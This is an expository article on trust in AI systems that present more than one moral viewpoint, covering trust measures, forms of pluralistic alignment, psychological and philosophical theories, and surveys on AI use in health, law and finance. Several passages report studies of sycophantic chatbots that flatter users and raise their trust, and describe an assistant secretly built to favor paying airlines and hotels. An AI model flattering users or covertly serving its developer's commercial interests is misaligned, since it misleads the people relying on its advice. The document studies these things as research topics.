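# Trust in AI systems that reflect more than one ethical viewpoint, and its role in adoption in health, law and finance

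## What it means to trust an AI and for an AI to reflect several moral views

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's willingness to depend on an AI system when something is at stake and the person cannot fully check the system's work. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists study it, and much of their research concerns whether people think a system is competent. A system's moral outlook now matters too, because people ask chatbots (programs that converse in ordinary language) about medical treatment, legal disputes and money, where people disagree about what is right as well as what is true.

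Suppose two patients have the same advanced cancer. One wants to live as long as possible and will accept almost any treatment for a few more months. The other wants to be comfortable and at home. Both ask the same AI system whether to have another round of chemotherapy. If it recommends the chemotherapy, it favors the first patient's view of how to spend the end of a life, and the second has a reason to distrust it even if its survival figures are correct. It could just describe both options, which the patients might find fair or might find useless. Or it could find out what each patient wants and advise accordingly. Each would then get advice that suits their wishes, but that advice could still be bad.

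### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and adoption

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make trust in a system well founded, whether or not anyone trusts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes this distinction for people and adds that trusting someone means accepting some vulnerability to them, so past a certain point, the more closely we monitor people, the less we trust them. By that standard, a patient who checks every chatbot answer with an oncologist doesn't trust the chatbot much. Reliance is acting on a system's output, with or without trust. Adoption is the taking up of a system for regular use by a person or an institution.

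Some philosophers doubt that anyone can trust a machine. Annette Baier held that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed. A broken alarm clock, for example, disappoints its owner without betraying them. If an AI has no goodwill or commitments to fall short of, people can only rely on it, as they do on the clock. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, allow that this may be correct but reply that people treat AI systems as things they can trust anyway. In a preprint they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This evidence about how people think is enough to make trust in AI worth measuring, but it does not show that the philosophers are wrong.

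Trustworthiness, trust, reliance and adoption often do not occur together. A program that reads scans might be more accurate than the radiologists who work beside it and still be distrusted because nobody can see how it reaches its answers. According to Everett and colleagues, the evidence is mixed on whether making a system's workings visible raises trust. People may also trust a system that is unreliable, such as a chatbot that invents a drug dosage in fluent, confident prose.

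People can also trust a system without relying on it. A patient may sincerely report trusting a system and then, with an operation at stake, do what the surgeon recommends. Everett and colleagues describe many studies in which people said they trusted an AI but did not use it, perhaps because they were anxious about new technology or thought the risk too high. Reliance without trust has had less attention, but there is some evidence for it. In a cross-cultural preprint they discuss, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their own judgments about as much after advice from either. Adoption is even less closely tied to trust. A nurse may use a triage program every day because the hospital bought it, while a lawyer may trust a tool that the firm forbids.

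Usage figures are poor evidence that the public trusts an AI system, and trust ratings are poor evidence that the system is trustworthy. Everett and colleagues argue for calibrated trust, meaning trust in proportion to how trustworthy the system is. On that view, more trust is not always better. If an experiment shows that a feature makes people trust a chatbot more, developers can use that finding to increase trust in bad chatbots as well as good ones.

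### Moral trust and performance trust

The cancer patients need the system's survival figures to be right. They also need it to be honest about those figures and to serve their interests rather than, say, the hospital's budget. Performance trust is the belief that a system is capable and dependable, and moral trust is the belief that it is honest, well-meaning and principled. Which matters more seems to depend on the system. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint covering 20 AI systems in which performance ratings were the stronger indicator of overall trust for Google Maps, while morality ratings were stronger for autonomous killer drones.

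Many trust questionnaires leave out morality. Of the twelve trust scales that Everett and colleagues tabulate, only six contain items on both performance and morality, so a survey of "trust in AI" can measure little more than perceived competence. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, or MDMT, measures the two separately. Its makers, Malle and Ullman, report in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023) that they began with 62 words and phrases and asked people to place each on a line between trust in an agent's capacities and personal trust. They expected two clusters but found four. Later, 92 people sorted 41 terms into between two and six unlabelled groups. Most used at least four, and the groupings supported a fifth cluster, benevolence.

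The current version has 20 items, which *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024), a study of touch between people and robots, lists in full:

| Kind of trust | Subscale | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Reliable | reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent |
| Performance | Competent | competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
| Moral | Ethical | ethical, principled, moral, has integrity |
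| Moral | Transparent | transparent, genuine, sincere, candid |
| Moral | Benevolent | benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill |

The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) reproduces the earlier version, which had 16 items and no benevolence subscale. Respondents rate how far each word describes the system, or tick "Does Not Fit" if the word seems absurd for a machine. They tick it more often for simple robots, and especially for the moral words.

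Researchers often measure trust with a shortened list of items. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a study of chatbots that flatter their users, participants scored ten items from 0 to 7. Six measured moral trust (moral, truthful, considerate, genuine, has integrity, has goodwill) and four measured performance trust (dependable, capable, consistent, meticulous).

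A known weakness of the measure is that scores on its subscales tend to rise and fall together, with correlations often above 0.5. Statistical analysis of the ratings usually finds two clusters, whereas the sorting study found five. Malle and Ullman suggest that people may have finer concepts of trust than they use when they judge a particular machine. They also have evidence that the subscales can vary separately. In Ullman's doctoral research, information about an agent's kindness changed the benevolence ratings more than the others. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery in a live chat raised performance trust by 8 percent and moral trust by 9 percent. Still, these near-identical figures could mean either that flattery raises both kinds of trust or that participants formed one overall impression and applied it to all ten words.

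None of the 20 items on the list measures value similarity, which is how close a person thinks a system's values are to their own. This omission matters for studying moral disagreement, because the patient who wants comfort could rate a system "principled" while rejecting its principles. A chatbot that presents every side might also score higher on "considerate" and lower on "principled", and a study that reports only a combined moral score would hide that difference.

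### Several values, and several ways of reasoning

Value pluralism, in moral philosophy, is the view that there are several basic moral values and that they do not all reduce to one. Monists think they do, and many utilitarians, for instance, hold that friendship matters only because it adds to well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) gives W. D. Ross as an example of a pluralist, because he thought that people have a number of distinct duties that do not share a common basis. Pluralists must explain how to compare values that have no common measure, and some accept that certain values cannot be ranked against each other. Pluralism also explains how someone can choose rightly and still have reason for regret. For example, a patient who chooses comfort over a longer life gives up months that were worth having, and comfort is a different good from those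 months.

Pluralists need not be relativists, and may think that many moral views are wrong. Value pluralism also differs from political pluralism, which concerns how far governments may restrict people's freedom to live by their own values. The distinction matters here because pluralistic AI is designed to take account of more than one defensible moral view. Its developers need not believe that value itself is plural, as long as they think two patients with different moral views can both be reasonable.

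Much of the experimental research contrasts two styles of moral reasoning. Utilitarian advice recommends whatever has the best overall results, even if it leaves some people worse off. Deontological advice follows moral rules and respects rights, even when breaking them would have better results. The stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) is a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing one healthy patient for the organs. If the killing has no other consequences, simple utilitarian reasoning requires it, while deontologists forbid it.

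Utilitarian and deontological reasoning can each lead someone to support or oppose assisted dying. A utilitarian might favour it because it ends suffering, or oppose it for fear that it would put pressure on frail people. One deontologist may hold that a doctor must never intend a death, and another that a competent adult has a right to decide. Some deontologists also distinguish switching off life support from giving a lethal drug, provided that the staff who disconnect the equipment also connected it and that it could justifiably have gone to another patient. A system that offers one utilitarian view and one deontological view therefore leaves out positions that people hold.

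### Three forms of pluralistic AI

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard division of pluralism in language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, into three forms. Their differences show up when a model is asked whether the law should allow a doctor to help a terminally ill adult to die.

**Overton pluralism** means that one answer sets out all the reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, political science's term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues define the window W(x) for a question x as the set of all reasonable answers, where an answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or if significant parts of the population agree with it. Asked about assisted dying, a model might reply that some people think a dying adult should be free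 to choose the time of death, and that refusing help prolongs suffering for no purpose; some think a doctor must never end a life, whatever the patient wants; some would allow it only with strict safeguards; and some oppose it because ill and disabled people might feel pushed towards it.

That differs from a balanced answer, which gives opposing sides equal room and does not choose between them. Equal room can mislead when one side has far more support, a problem called false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has. Somebody must also decide which views are reasonable enough to include, and people disagree about which views on assisted dying qualify.

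**Steerable pluralism** means that someone can set the system to answer from a chosen outlook, such as the user's own. Formally, the model receives a question x and an attribute a (a value, a school of thought, a culture) and must produce a reply that faithfully reflects a. Asked about assisted dying, a model set to traditional Catholic teaching would oppose it because intentionally ending an innocent life is wrong even to relieve pain, though a patient may refuse burdensome treatment. If the chosen outlook put personal autonomy first, the model would accept assisted dying for a competent patient who has made a settled choice. Steering can lead to stereotyping, since many Catholics favour assisted dying and a system that infers their answer from the label would misrepresent them. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, add that a changed answer proves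 little unless it is faithful to the outlook. They also distinguish steerable pluralism from personalization, because a system can predict what one user will like without representing disagreement among people.

Under **distributional pluralism**, the probability that a model gives a particular answer to a question should match the share of some population that would give that answer. Suppose 55 percent of a country would say yes to assisted dying, 30 percent would say yes only with strict safeguards and 15 percent would say no. If the model were asked in a hundred separate conversations, it would say yes about 55 times, yes only with strict safeguards about 30 times and no about 15 times. The developers have to choose the population, and no choice is obvious for a chatbot with users all over the world.

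A model that matches overall opinion can also be badly wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' views still reproduces the overall 50-50 split. If the groups were religious and secular citizens, a system could match national opinion on assisted dying exactly while attributing each group's views to the other.

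Sorensen and colleagues do not rank the three forms, and they doubt that one model can always satisfy all of them. They associate Overton pluralism with giving advice, steerable pluralism with customization and distributional pluralism with simulating what a population thinks. The distributional form seems a poor fit for someone seeking advice, because a patient who asks once gets one opinion, chosen more or less at random, and cannot tell that the system is pluralistic. That leaves the two cancer patients with a choice between an Overton answer that they could both read and a steerable system that would give each of them a different answer. The steerable system should do better if shared values earn trust, and the Overton answer should do better if even-handedness does. Of the two, only the Overton approach gives people who disagree a single answer they could all trust.

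### The evidence and its weak points

Research on that choice includes theory, surveys, controlled experiments, audits of chatbots and studies within medicine, law and finance. Theories give reasons to expect an effect, but only data can show whether it exists and how large it is. Surveys reach many people, but they record stated attitudes, which may not match what people do. Comparisons between countries are even less reliable, because people in different cultures may use the same rating scale differently.

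Experiments can show cause and effect because researchers randomly assign participants to one system or another, but many rely on imagined scenarios, which can change the size of a result. Cheng and colleagues had 804 people read about somebody else's conflict and imagine themselves in it, and had 800 people discuss a conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Flattery made participants surer that they were in the right by about two points on a seven-point scale in the imagined version and about one point in the live version. The two versions differed in other ways, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much imagining a scenario changes the result. Even the live chat was a single session, whereas a patient or client may consult a system for months.

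Both versions recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, warn that participants on such platforms can be demographically unrepresentative, that hired raters and actual users judge systems differently, and that AI agents can increasingly pass as human respondents. Audits need no participants, because researchers put questions to chatbots and classify the replies. They can show how many moral views a system represents, which bears on its trustworthiness, but not whether anyone trusts it. Studies within a sector come closest to real decisions, but they often involve small or specialised groups, and a result about one hospital's diagnostic tool may not apply to a chatbot that drafts wills. All of this work except the theory can become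 outdated, because people's attitudes change as they get used to AI, and a finding about the chatbots of 2023 may not hold for those of 2026.

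## Theories of why shared values or even-handedness should earn trust

A cancer patient who can't check the survival figures an AI system gives them needs some other basis for trusting it. Psychologists who study trust disagree about what that basis is. Some think people decide whether to trust an adviser by whether it shares their values. Others think people can trust an adviser whose values differ from theirs, as long as those values are acceptable and the adviser is fair. Researchers developed both theories in the 1990s to explain trust in people and institutions, so applying them to today's AI systems involves some guesswork.

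### Salient value similarity

In the 1990s the psychologists Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich argued that public trust in the bodies that manage hazards such as nuclear waste depends on whether those bodies seem to share people's values. The usual explanation was that people trust an agency when they have evidence that it is competent and responsible. Earle and Cvetkovich objected that people trust partly to avoid working through a complicated subject, and collecting such evidence adds to the work. Judging whether an agency seems to share one's values is easier. The values that count are the salient ones, meaning those that bear on the matter at hand. A patient who wants comfort, for example, would judge an AI system by whether it seems to prioritize comfort, and probably not by its answers about taxes.

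*Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception* (Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth, 2000) surveyed students at the University of Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. The answers fitted very well with the researchers' model, in which shared values produce trust and trust makes a technology seem safer and more useful. But a survey cannot show what causes what. Students who already liked nuclear power may have trusted the people who run it for that reason, and then credited them with good values. *Trust and Risk Perception*, a later review of this research, calls for experiments to test whether trust follows from people's attitudes.

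Earle and Cvetkovich also devised a questionnaire to measure value similarity, which the MDMT does not cover. Respondents mark six seven-point scales, with ends such as "share my values" and "different values", or "thinks like me" and "thinks unlike me". Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman later applied the theory to artificial agents in *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (2021).

Siegrist, Earle and Heinz Gutscher gave competence a larger place in the theory in *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model in the Applied Context* (2003). In their version, trust is based on value similarity and confidence on past performance, and either can lead people to cooperate. Trust can also affect confidence, because people may judge an adviser's mistakes less harshly when they like the adviser's motives. If the same is true of AI, users might forgive more errors in a chatbot that shares their morals.

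One assumption behind the theory, that people rely on trust when they know little, now looks doubtful. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated a study of 90 students in which trust in the authorities went with lower perceived risk only when the students felt ignorant. With 1,070 participants and 33 risks, the link was slightly stronger when people felt well informed (a standardized coefficient of −0.18, against −0.15 when they felt poorly informed). The new study measured confidence in the authorities rather than shared values, so it does not refute the claim that shared values earn trust. In an exploratory analysis, trust mattered a little more to people who felt they had little control over a risk, as even a well-informed cancer patient may.

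### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Management research has a different standard account, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995). They also define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. They think it depends on how readily a person trusts in general and on three qualities the person sees in the other party: ability (skill in the relevant area), benevolence (wanting to do the truster good, apart from any profit) and integrity (keeping to principles the truster finds acceptable).

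Their example is an employee choosing a mentor. A brilliant and honest manager with no particular attachment to the employee might report a mistake the employee had confided, because that helps the company. A kind manager who doesn't understand the company might seriously damage the employee's career. Doubt about any of the three qualities can therefore undermine trust, although some trust may survive a weakness in one.

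Integrity, as Mayer and colleagues define it, requires less than value similarity does. They distinguish it from "value congruence", a match between two sets of values, because the truster only has to find the other party's principles acceptable. A patient who wants comfort may respect a doctor's commitment to prolonging life without sharing it. A strong sense of justice, consistent behavior and a match between words and actions also count towards integrity. An AI system that treated opposing views fairly could meet all of these conditions without agreeing with any particular person.

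Mayer and colleagues also expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when people can learn about it from others, and benevolence to matter more as the two parties continue to deal with each other. If that applies to AI, an experiment with a single chat session will mostly measure first judgments of integrity and reveal little about benevolence.

### Three predictions for AI

The **shared-values prediction** is that people trust the system that takes their side. It follows directly from salient value similarity.

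The **fairness prediction** is that people put more trust in a system that treats all views fairly. It draws on the idea that justice is part of integrity, and on research about procedural justice, the sense that a decision was reached fairly whatever its outcome. Colquitt and Rodell's *Justice, Trust, and Trustworthiness*, a study of employees and their supervisors, draws partly on fairness heuristic theory, which holds that people who are unsure whether to trust an authority use its fairness as a shortcut for deciding. There is also some evidence that people don't simply want institutions to share their values. *Are we on the same page?* (Palomo Vélez, Perlaviciute and colleagues, 2024) studied three institutions in the Dutch energy sector and found that people trusted an institution more when they thought it cared more about the environment than they did, or was less selfish than they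 were. Perhaps people compare institutions with an ideal, and for many of them the ideal adviser is unbiased.

The **competence prediction** is that shared values matter little once a system is plainly good at its job. If people use shared values as a substitute for evidence of competence, they should rely on them less when they have that evidence.

An experiment could distinguish between these predictions by giving each person a system that agrees with them, one that opposes them and one that is even-handed. Only some participants would see a record of each system's accuracy. The predictions would differ as follows.

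| Prediction | Even-handed system compared with the agreeing one | When people see that the systems are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Shared values | People trust the agreeing system more | The difference remains |
| Fairness | People trust the even-handed system more | The difference remains |
| Competence | Either may lead while accuracy is unknown | The difference mostly disappears |

Comparing an even-handed system with one with opposing values would do little to distinguish the shared-values theory from the fairness theory, because both predict that people will trust the even-handed system more. Researchers should also ask participants how similar each system's values are to their own, because someone who prizes fairness may feel that an even-handed system shares their values, which makes the two theories hard to tell apart.

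Even if studies clearly showed that people most trust systems that share their values, it wouldn't follow that a hospital should buy a system that favours one side. Suppose cancer patients rate their trust at 8 out of 10 for a system that reflects their values, 6 for an even-handed one and 2 for one that reflects the opposing side's values. If the hospital can install only one system and its patients are evenly split, a partisan system averages 5 and the even-handed one averages 6. With these ratings, a partisan system averages higher only when more than two-thirds of the patients are on its side, and the remaining patients would then have a system they hardly trust.

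The closest experiment to the ideal one used human advisers. Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, asked 152 students to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as rock climbing and working in construction. Each student had two advisers, one from a government agency and one from a consumer organization. One adviser's estimates were typically off by about 5 percent and the other's by about 20 percent. One adviser had answered five questions about values (such as whether "money matters more than most things") exactly as the student had, and the other had given the opposite answers. Students learned the true risk after each estimate for 16 activities, but not for another 16.

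The researchers asked the students how far they trusted each source, and also worked out how far the students had used the advice. For each estimate they calculated

relative trust in the better adviser = |J − W| / (|J − W| + |J − B|),

where J is the student's judgment, W the worse adviser's figure and B the better adviser's. A score of 0.5 means equal use of both. If the better adviser says 10 deaths per million, the worse says 20 and the student settles on 12, the score is 8/(8 + 2), or 0.8.

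Students relied more on the accurate adviser, with average scores of 0.61 when that was the government agency and 0.58 when it was the consumer organization. They also put more trust in the adviser who shared their values. The two effects did not interact, though a sample of this size could miss a modest interaction. The result is evidence against the competence prediction, because values still made a difference even though the students had watched both advisers' records build up over 16 rounds. It is also slightly worrying, because a person's opinion about money has no bearing on how many rock climbers die. The experiment cannot test the fairness prediction because it had no even-handed adviser.

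Twyman and colleagues also found that the accurate adviser's lead was larger in the students' behavior than in their ratings, so questionnaires may understate how much competence matters. The correlation between rated value similarity and stated trust was only 0.25 to 0.30, whereas Earle and Cvetkovich had found 0.66 and 0.68 for a nuclear waste agency. Value similarity therefore explained under 10 percent of the variation in trust, compared with about 45 percent for the agency. Twyman and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to their wider range of hazards. Another possible explanation is that values matter more for morally contested subjects such as nuclear waste than for subjects such as canoeing.

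The competence prediction has two further problems for chatbots. First, Everett and colleagues report a meta-analysis in which performance predicted trust in all five kinds of AI studied, but was less important for chatbots and social robots than for general algorithms and self-driving vehicles. Second, it is unclear what competence on a moral question would look like. Later events can show that a survival estimate was wrong, but not that a patient was wrong to choose comfort care.

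### Whether anyone can trust a machine

All three predictions assume that trust in an AI system is possible. Mayer and colleagues limit their definition to parties whom the truster perceives as acting "with volition", and many philosophers deny that AI has any. *In AI We Trust* tests AI against three accounts of trust. The affective account requires the trusted party to be moved by goodwill, and AI has no emotions. The normative account requires the trusted party to be answerable for what it does, and nobody can hold a program responsible. AI does satisfy the rational account, which requires only well-founded predictions about behavior, but the paper argues that this is reliance rather than trust. It adds that calling AI trustworthy draws attention away from the people who build and use it.

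Part of that worry has some experimental support. Everett and colleagues cite a simulated drone-strike task in which people felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI assisted them.

*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) collects several replies. One is the familiar point that people treat AI as something they can trust anyway. Another is that mere reliance depends on regular behavior, and AI systems are too opaque and unpredictable for that, so using them involves the uncertainty typical of trust. This second reply seems weak, because the weather is also uncertain and nobody trusts it in the relevant sense.

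The more convincing reply is that people can trust a system in a derived sense, by trusting those who design, test and oversee it. Manzini and colleagues describe a user who thinks of an assistant as a friend that books holidays to suit the user's tastes, when its developer designed it to favor airlines and hotels that pay. The company has arguably betrayed the user, though the software has not. Because this reply directs trust and blame at people, it is consistent with most of the philosophers' case and also addresses the complaint about responsibility. On this account, moral trust in a system that presents several moral views is largely trust in whoever chose those views.

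Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, look for an account of trust in AI that requires more than reliability but less than full moral agency. They model trust in AI on trust in institutions, and limit their account to systems that help decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit or a harm. Such a system is trustworthy if it is competent, responds to the morally important facts of the case and gives public evidence of both. The second condition is difficult to meet where people disagree about which facts are morally important.

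### When trust in an assistant is justified

Manzini and colleagues argue that trust in an AI assistant is justified only if the assistant can do what it is supposed to do and is aligned with the user's values and interests. Its developers need the skill to make it competent, and the skill, motives and commitments to align it. A medical assistant trained on an internet forum where non-experts swap advice could sound caring and still give dangerous recommendations.

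Users can rarely check what an AI system optimizes for, since its developers know far more about this than they do. Manzini and colleagues therefore want evidence from the assistant's design, the developer's practices and outside oversight. They count trust as justified when the user's evidence gives good reason for it, so a well-informed user can be justified in trusting a system and still be wrong.

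The argument that competence is not enough seems sound, as the example of the paid-for hotel bookings shows. The case for requiring alignment is less clear, because a person's values and interests can conflict. A user may value being told that they are right, but a chatbot that always says so does not serve their interests. The requirement also fits one user better than many. If alignment means agreement, no single system can be aligned with both cancer patients. But Manzini and colleagues define alignment to include integrity in Mayer and colleagues' sense, so a system that follows principles both patients find acceptable might be enough. Their account is therefore compatible with both steerable and even-handed systems.

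They also note that distrust may be concentrated in particular social groups, who would then miss out on any benefits of the technology. This gives some reason to prefer a system that people of different outlooks can all accept.

### Fair authority among people who disagree

The political philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known argument that people who disagree about morality can accept the same rules. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he observed that free people who reason carefully still end up with different religions and moralities. He thought they could nonetheless support the same basic political rules, each for their own reasons, if the rules were fair terms that all could reasonably accept. In a hospital, a Catholic patient might accept an AI system that honestly sets out every lawful option because it doesn't push anyone towards death, and a secular patient might accept it because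 it leaves the choice to the patient.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel takes a similar approach to AI. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues argue that assistants must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society. They also argue that an assistant's governing principles should suit the field it works in and come from fair deliberation across society. On this view, a developer doesn't have to discover the correct morality before building a system, and may not impose its own.

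Rawls was writing about the state, which people cannot easily leave. Someone who uses a chatbot at home can switch to another if they dislike it, so they have little need for one that everybody could accept. His argument applies better to people who can't choose the system, such as a patient whose hospital has bought only one or a claimant whose court uses software to sort cases.

The argument is also about what people could reasonably accept, which may not be what they actually trust. Evidence from politics is mildly encouraging. In *Social and Political Trust*, Vallier (2019) reviews the empirical research and concludes that liberal democratic and market institutions do a lot to sustain trust in government in a diverse society, though less to sustain trust between strangers. But according to the Mercatus Center's critique of Vallier's *Trust in a Polarized Age*, polarization may come from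 resentment at social change and alienation among people who dislike the liberal story itself. Fairer justifications wouldn't win those people over. An even-handed chatbot may meet the same resistance from users who see even-handedness as one more partisan position.

### Objections to pluralistic AI

A common complaint is that a system with no view of its own lacks integrity, like a doctor who tells religious patients that assisted dying is wrong and secular patients that it is fine. The usual reply is that integrity can consist in keeping to the principles of a role. A good mediator is honest and fair without taking a side, and a chatbot could do likewise by giving everyone the same full account of a dispute. This reply works less well for steerable systems, which tell different people different things. They are more like advocates, who mislead nobody because everyone knows they speak for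 a client. A steerable system would need to be just as open about whose outlook it is using, since users could otherwise mistake a reflection of their own views for independent agreement. Any usable system also has some views, because it has to refuse to treat certain positions, such as a defense of slavery, as respectable options.

Critics also worry that setting out every view leads to relativism, the idea that no moral view is better than another. This doesn't logically follow, because describing a view is different from endorsing it. A system can also correct false claims within a moral argument, such as an outdated survival figure that someone gives as a reason for refusing chemotherapy. But readers may still conclude from a list of positions that the choice between them is arbitrary, and only experiments can show how often they do. Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable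 answer makes the problem harder, because it includes any view that a significant part of the population holds, and so would include a popular prejudice. A developer who wants to avoid relativism has to rely more on evidence and argument than on how many people hold a view.

Someone still has to decide which views count as reasonable. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed 43 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences and concluded that trustworthiness is a contested idea "shaped by those with the power to define it". A few companies could define reasonableness in the same way, setting the limits of moral debate for their users while appearing neutral. Defenders of pluralistic AI can answer that building a system with a single outlook means making an even larger choice of this kind, and that a pluralistic developer can at least publish its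 list of views and let outsiders challenge it. Gabriel and colleagues would leave the governing principles to fair deliberation. But someone must then decide who takes part, and it isn't obvious which society should deliberate when a chatbot has users in many countries. Rawls faced a version of this problem. His consensus covered only reasonable citizens, meaning roughly those willing to offer others fair terms and keep to them, and people outside it had no particular reason to trust the result.

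## Surveys of trust and use in sensitive sectors

The largest recent survey of trust in AI comes from the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which helped fund it. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and January 2025. They asked each person about one randomly chosen kind of AI: AI that informs decisions about diagnosing and treating patients, AI that informs hiring and promotion, generative AI (the kind behind chatbots) or AI in general.

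The main question was "How willing are you to trust" the system, with seven possible answers from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing". It covered both relying on the system's output and sharing information with it, so it comes close to measuring willingness to depend on the system. Of the respondents, 46 percent were willing to trust it, and the rest were unwilling or undecided. The figure was 57 percent in emerging economies and 39 percent in advanced ones, though some of that gap may come from how people in different countries use rating scales.

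### Health, law and money

People were most willing to trust AI in healthcare, at 52 percent, compared with 44 percent for generative AI and 42 percent for hiring and promotion. Respondents were randomly assigned a system to answer about, so the difference probably comes from the kind of AI rather than from who answered. Healthcare came first in 42 of the 47 countries. Gillespie and colleagues suggest this is because people see a direct benefit in more precise diagnosis and already trust doctors.

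They had no legal or financial system on their list. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 American adults in April 2026, covers all three sectors in one question about what AI should do:

| Task for AI | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Offer advice on investments and finance | 39% | 34% |
| Give personalized legal advice | 27% | 45% |
| Provide medical information without a definitive diagnosis or treatment plan | 27% | 54% |
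| Provide definitive diagnoses or treatment plans | 18% | 59% |

Healthcare comes last in YouGov's survey. The two results are compatible, because the Melbourne researchers described AI that informs decisions about patients, which suggests that a clinician is still involved, whereas YouGov's respondents had to imagine AI dealing with the patient directly. A cancer patient may be glad for an oncologist to consult an AI system but still not want a chatbot to choose the treatment. The surveys also covered different countries, and approval isn't the same as trust, since someone might think AI should be free to answer legal questions but not believe its answers.

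These surveys don't support a fixed ranking of health, law and finance. In December 2025 YouGov found distrust of AI especially high in finance and healthcare, but the following April more Americans favored AI financial advice than opposed it. The evidence on law is even thinner, and one item in one American poll is too little to conclude much from. Trust may depend more on who gives the advice, and whether a professional takes responsibility for it, than on the subject.

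### AI and the companies that make it

Gillespie and colleagues also asked how much confidence people had in various organizations to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. In advanced economies, 64 percent had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies and 58 percent in their government, compared with at least 78 percent in universities and healthcare institutions. Only 30 percent had high or very high confidence in big technology companies. Since 39 percent were willing to trust AI, the companies look more trusted than AI if moderate confidence counts as trust, but less trusted if only high confidence does.

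Newer polls seem to show less trust in AI companies. According to Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026), surveys in Europe and America show that people trust the makers of AI even less than AI itself. In a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 Americans, described in Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 44 percent of daily users trusted the chief executives of AI companies and 34 percent trusted Congress, while the general public trusted Congress more than the executives.

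Politics also seems to affect trust in AI. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). By August 2026 the figures were 44 and 56 percent, but the national figure hid these opposite shifts, staying at about 46 percent. Better chatbots can't easily explain why one party's confidence rose as the other's fell. A change in which party Americans associate with the AI industry would explain the reversal and fit the theory that people trust those who share their values, but the poll has no direct evidence of such a change.

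### How far trust predicts use

In the Melbourne data, people who trusted AI more also used it more often. The correlation was 0.48, which, when squared, means that trust is associated with about 23 percent of the variation in use. Trust is therefore a useful predictor of use, but most of the variation is related to other factors. Trust correlated more strongly with acceptance, meaning approval of the system's use, at 0.70, or about 49 percent of the variation.

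Part of the difference between 0.48 and 0.70 is probably due to how the questions were asked. Someone might rate their trust in hiring software and then report how often they use AI tools of any kind, whereas the trust and acceptance questions were about the same system. Pooling the countries could inflate the link between trust and use, since people in emerging economies report more of both.

Gillespie and colleagues then fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several links at once, given an assumption about which things influence which. They assumed that four sets of beliefs influence trust, and that trust and those beliefs influence acceptance. The link from trust to acceptance was 0.43. The last column below multiplies each set's link to trust by 0.43 and adds its direct link to acceptance. For institutions, this is 0.62 × 0.43 + 0.17, or 0.44.

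| Belief | Link to trust | Direct link to acceptance | Total link to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws are adequate and organizations will use AI well | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| AI brings benefits | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| One understands AI and can use it | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| AI brings risks | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

Confidence in institutions is by far the best predictor of trust. This fits the view that people trust an AI system largely by trusting those who build, deploy and regulate it. But the study's measure of trust combined willingness to trust AI with ratings of its trustworthiness, and the outcome it measured was approval rather than use. The study also didn't measure value similarity, so the model can't show whether people have confidence in an institution because they think it shares their values.

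Trust and use can also move in opposite directions. In 17 countries that the Melbourne team surveyed twice, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52 percent in 2022 to 43 percent in 2024, while more employees took up AI at work. Gillespie and colleagues think that people encountered errors in AI output and adjusted their trust. If so, part of the decline brought trust closer to what the systems deserved. Use has since kept growing in the United States, where the share of adults who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51 percent in April 2025 to 38 percent that November, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026).

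### Why people use systems they distrust

In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 63 percent of Americans had used AI and 58 percent trusted it little or not at all. These figures add up to 121 percent, so at least 21 percent of Americans had used AI but had little or no trust in it.

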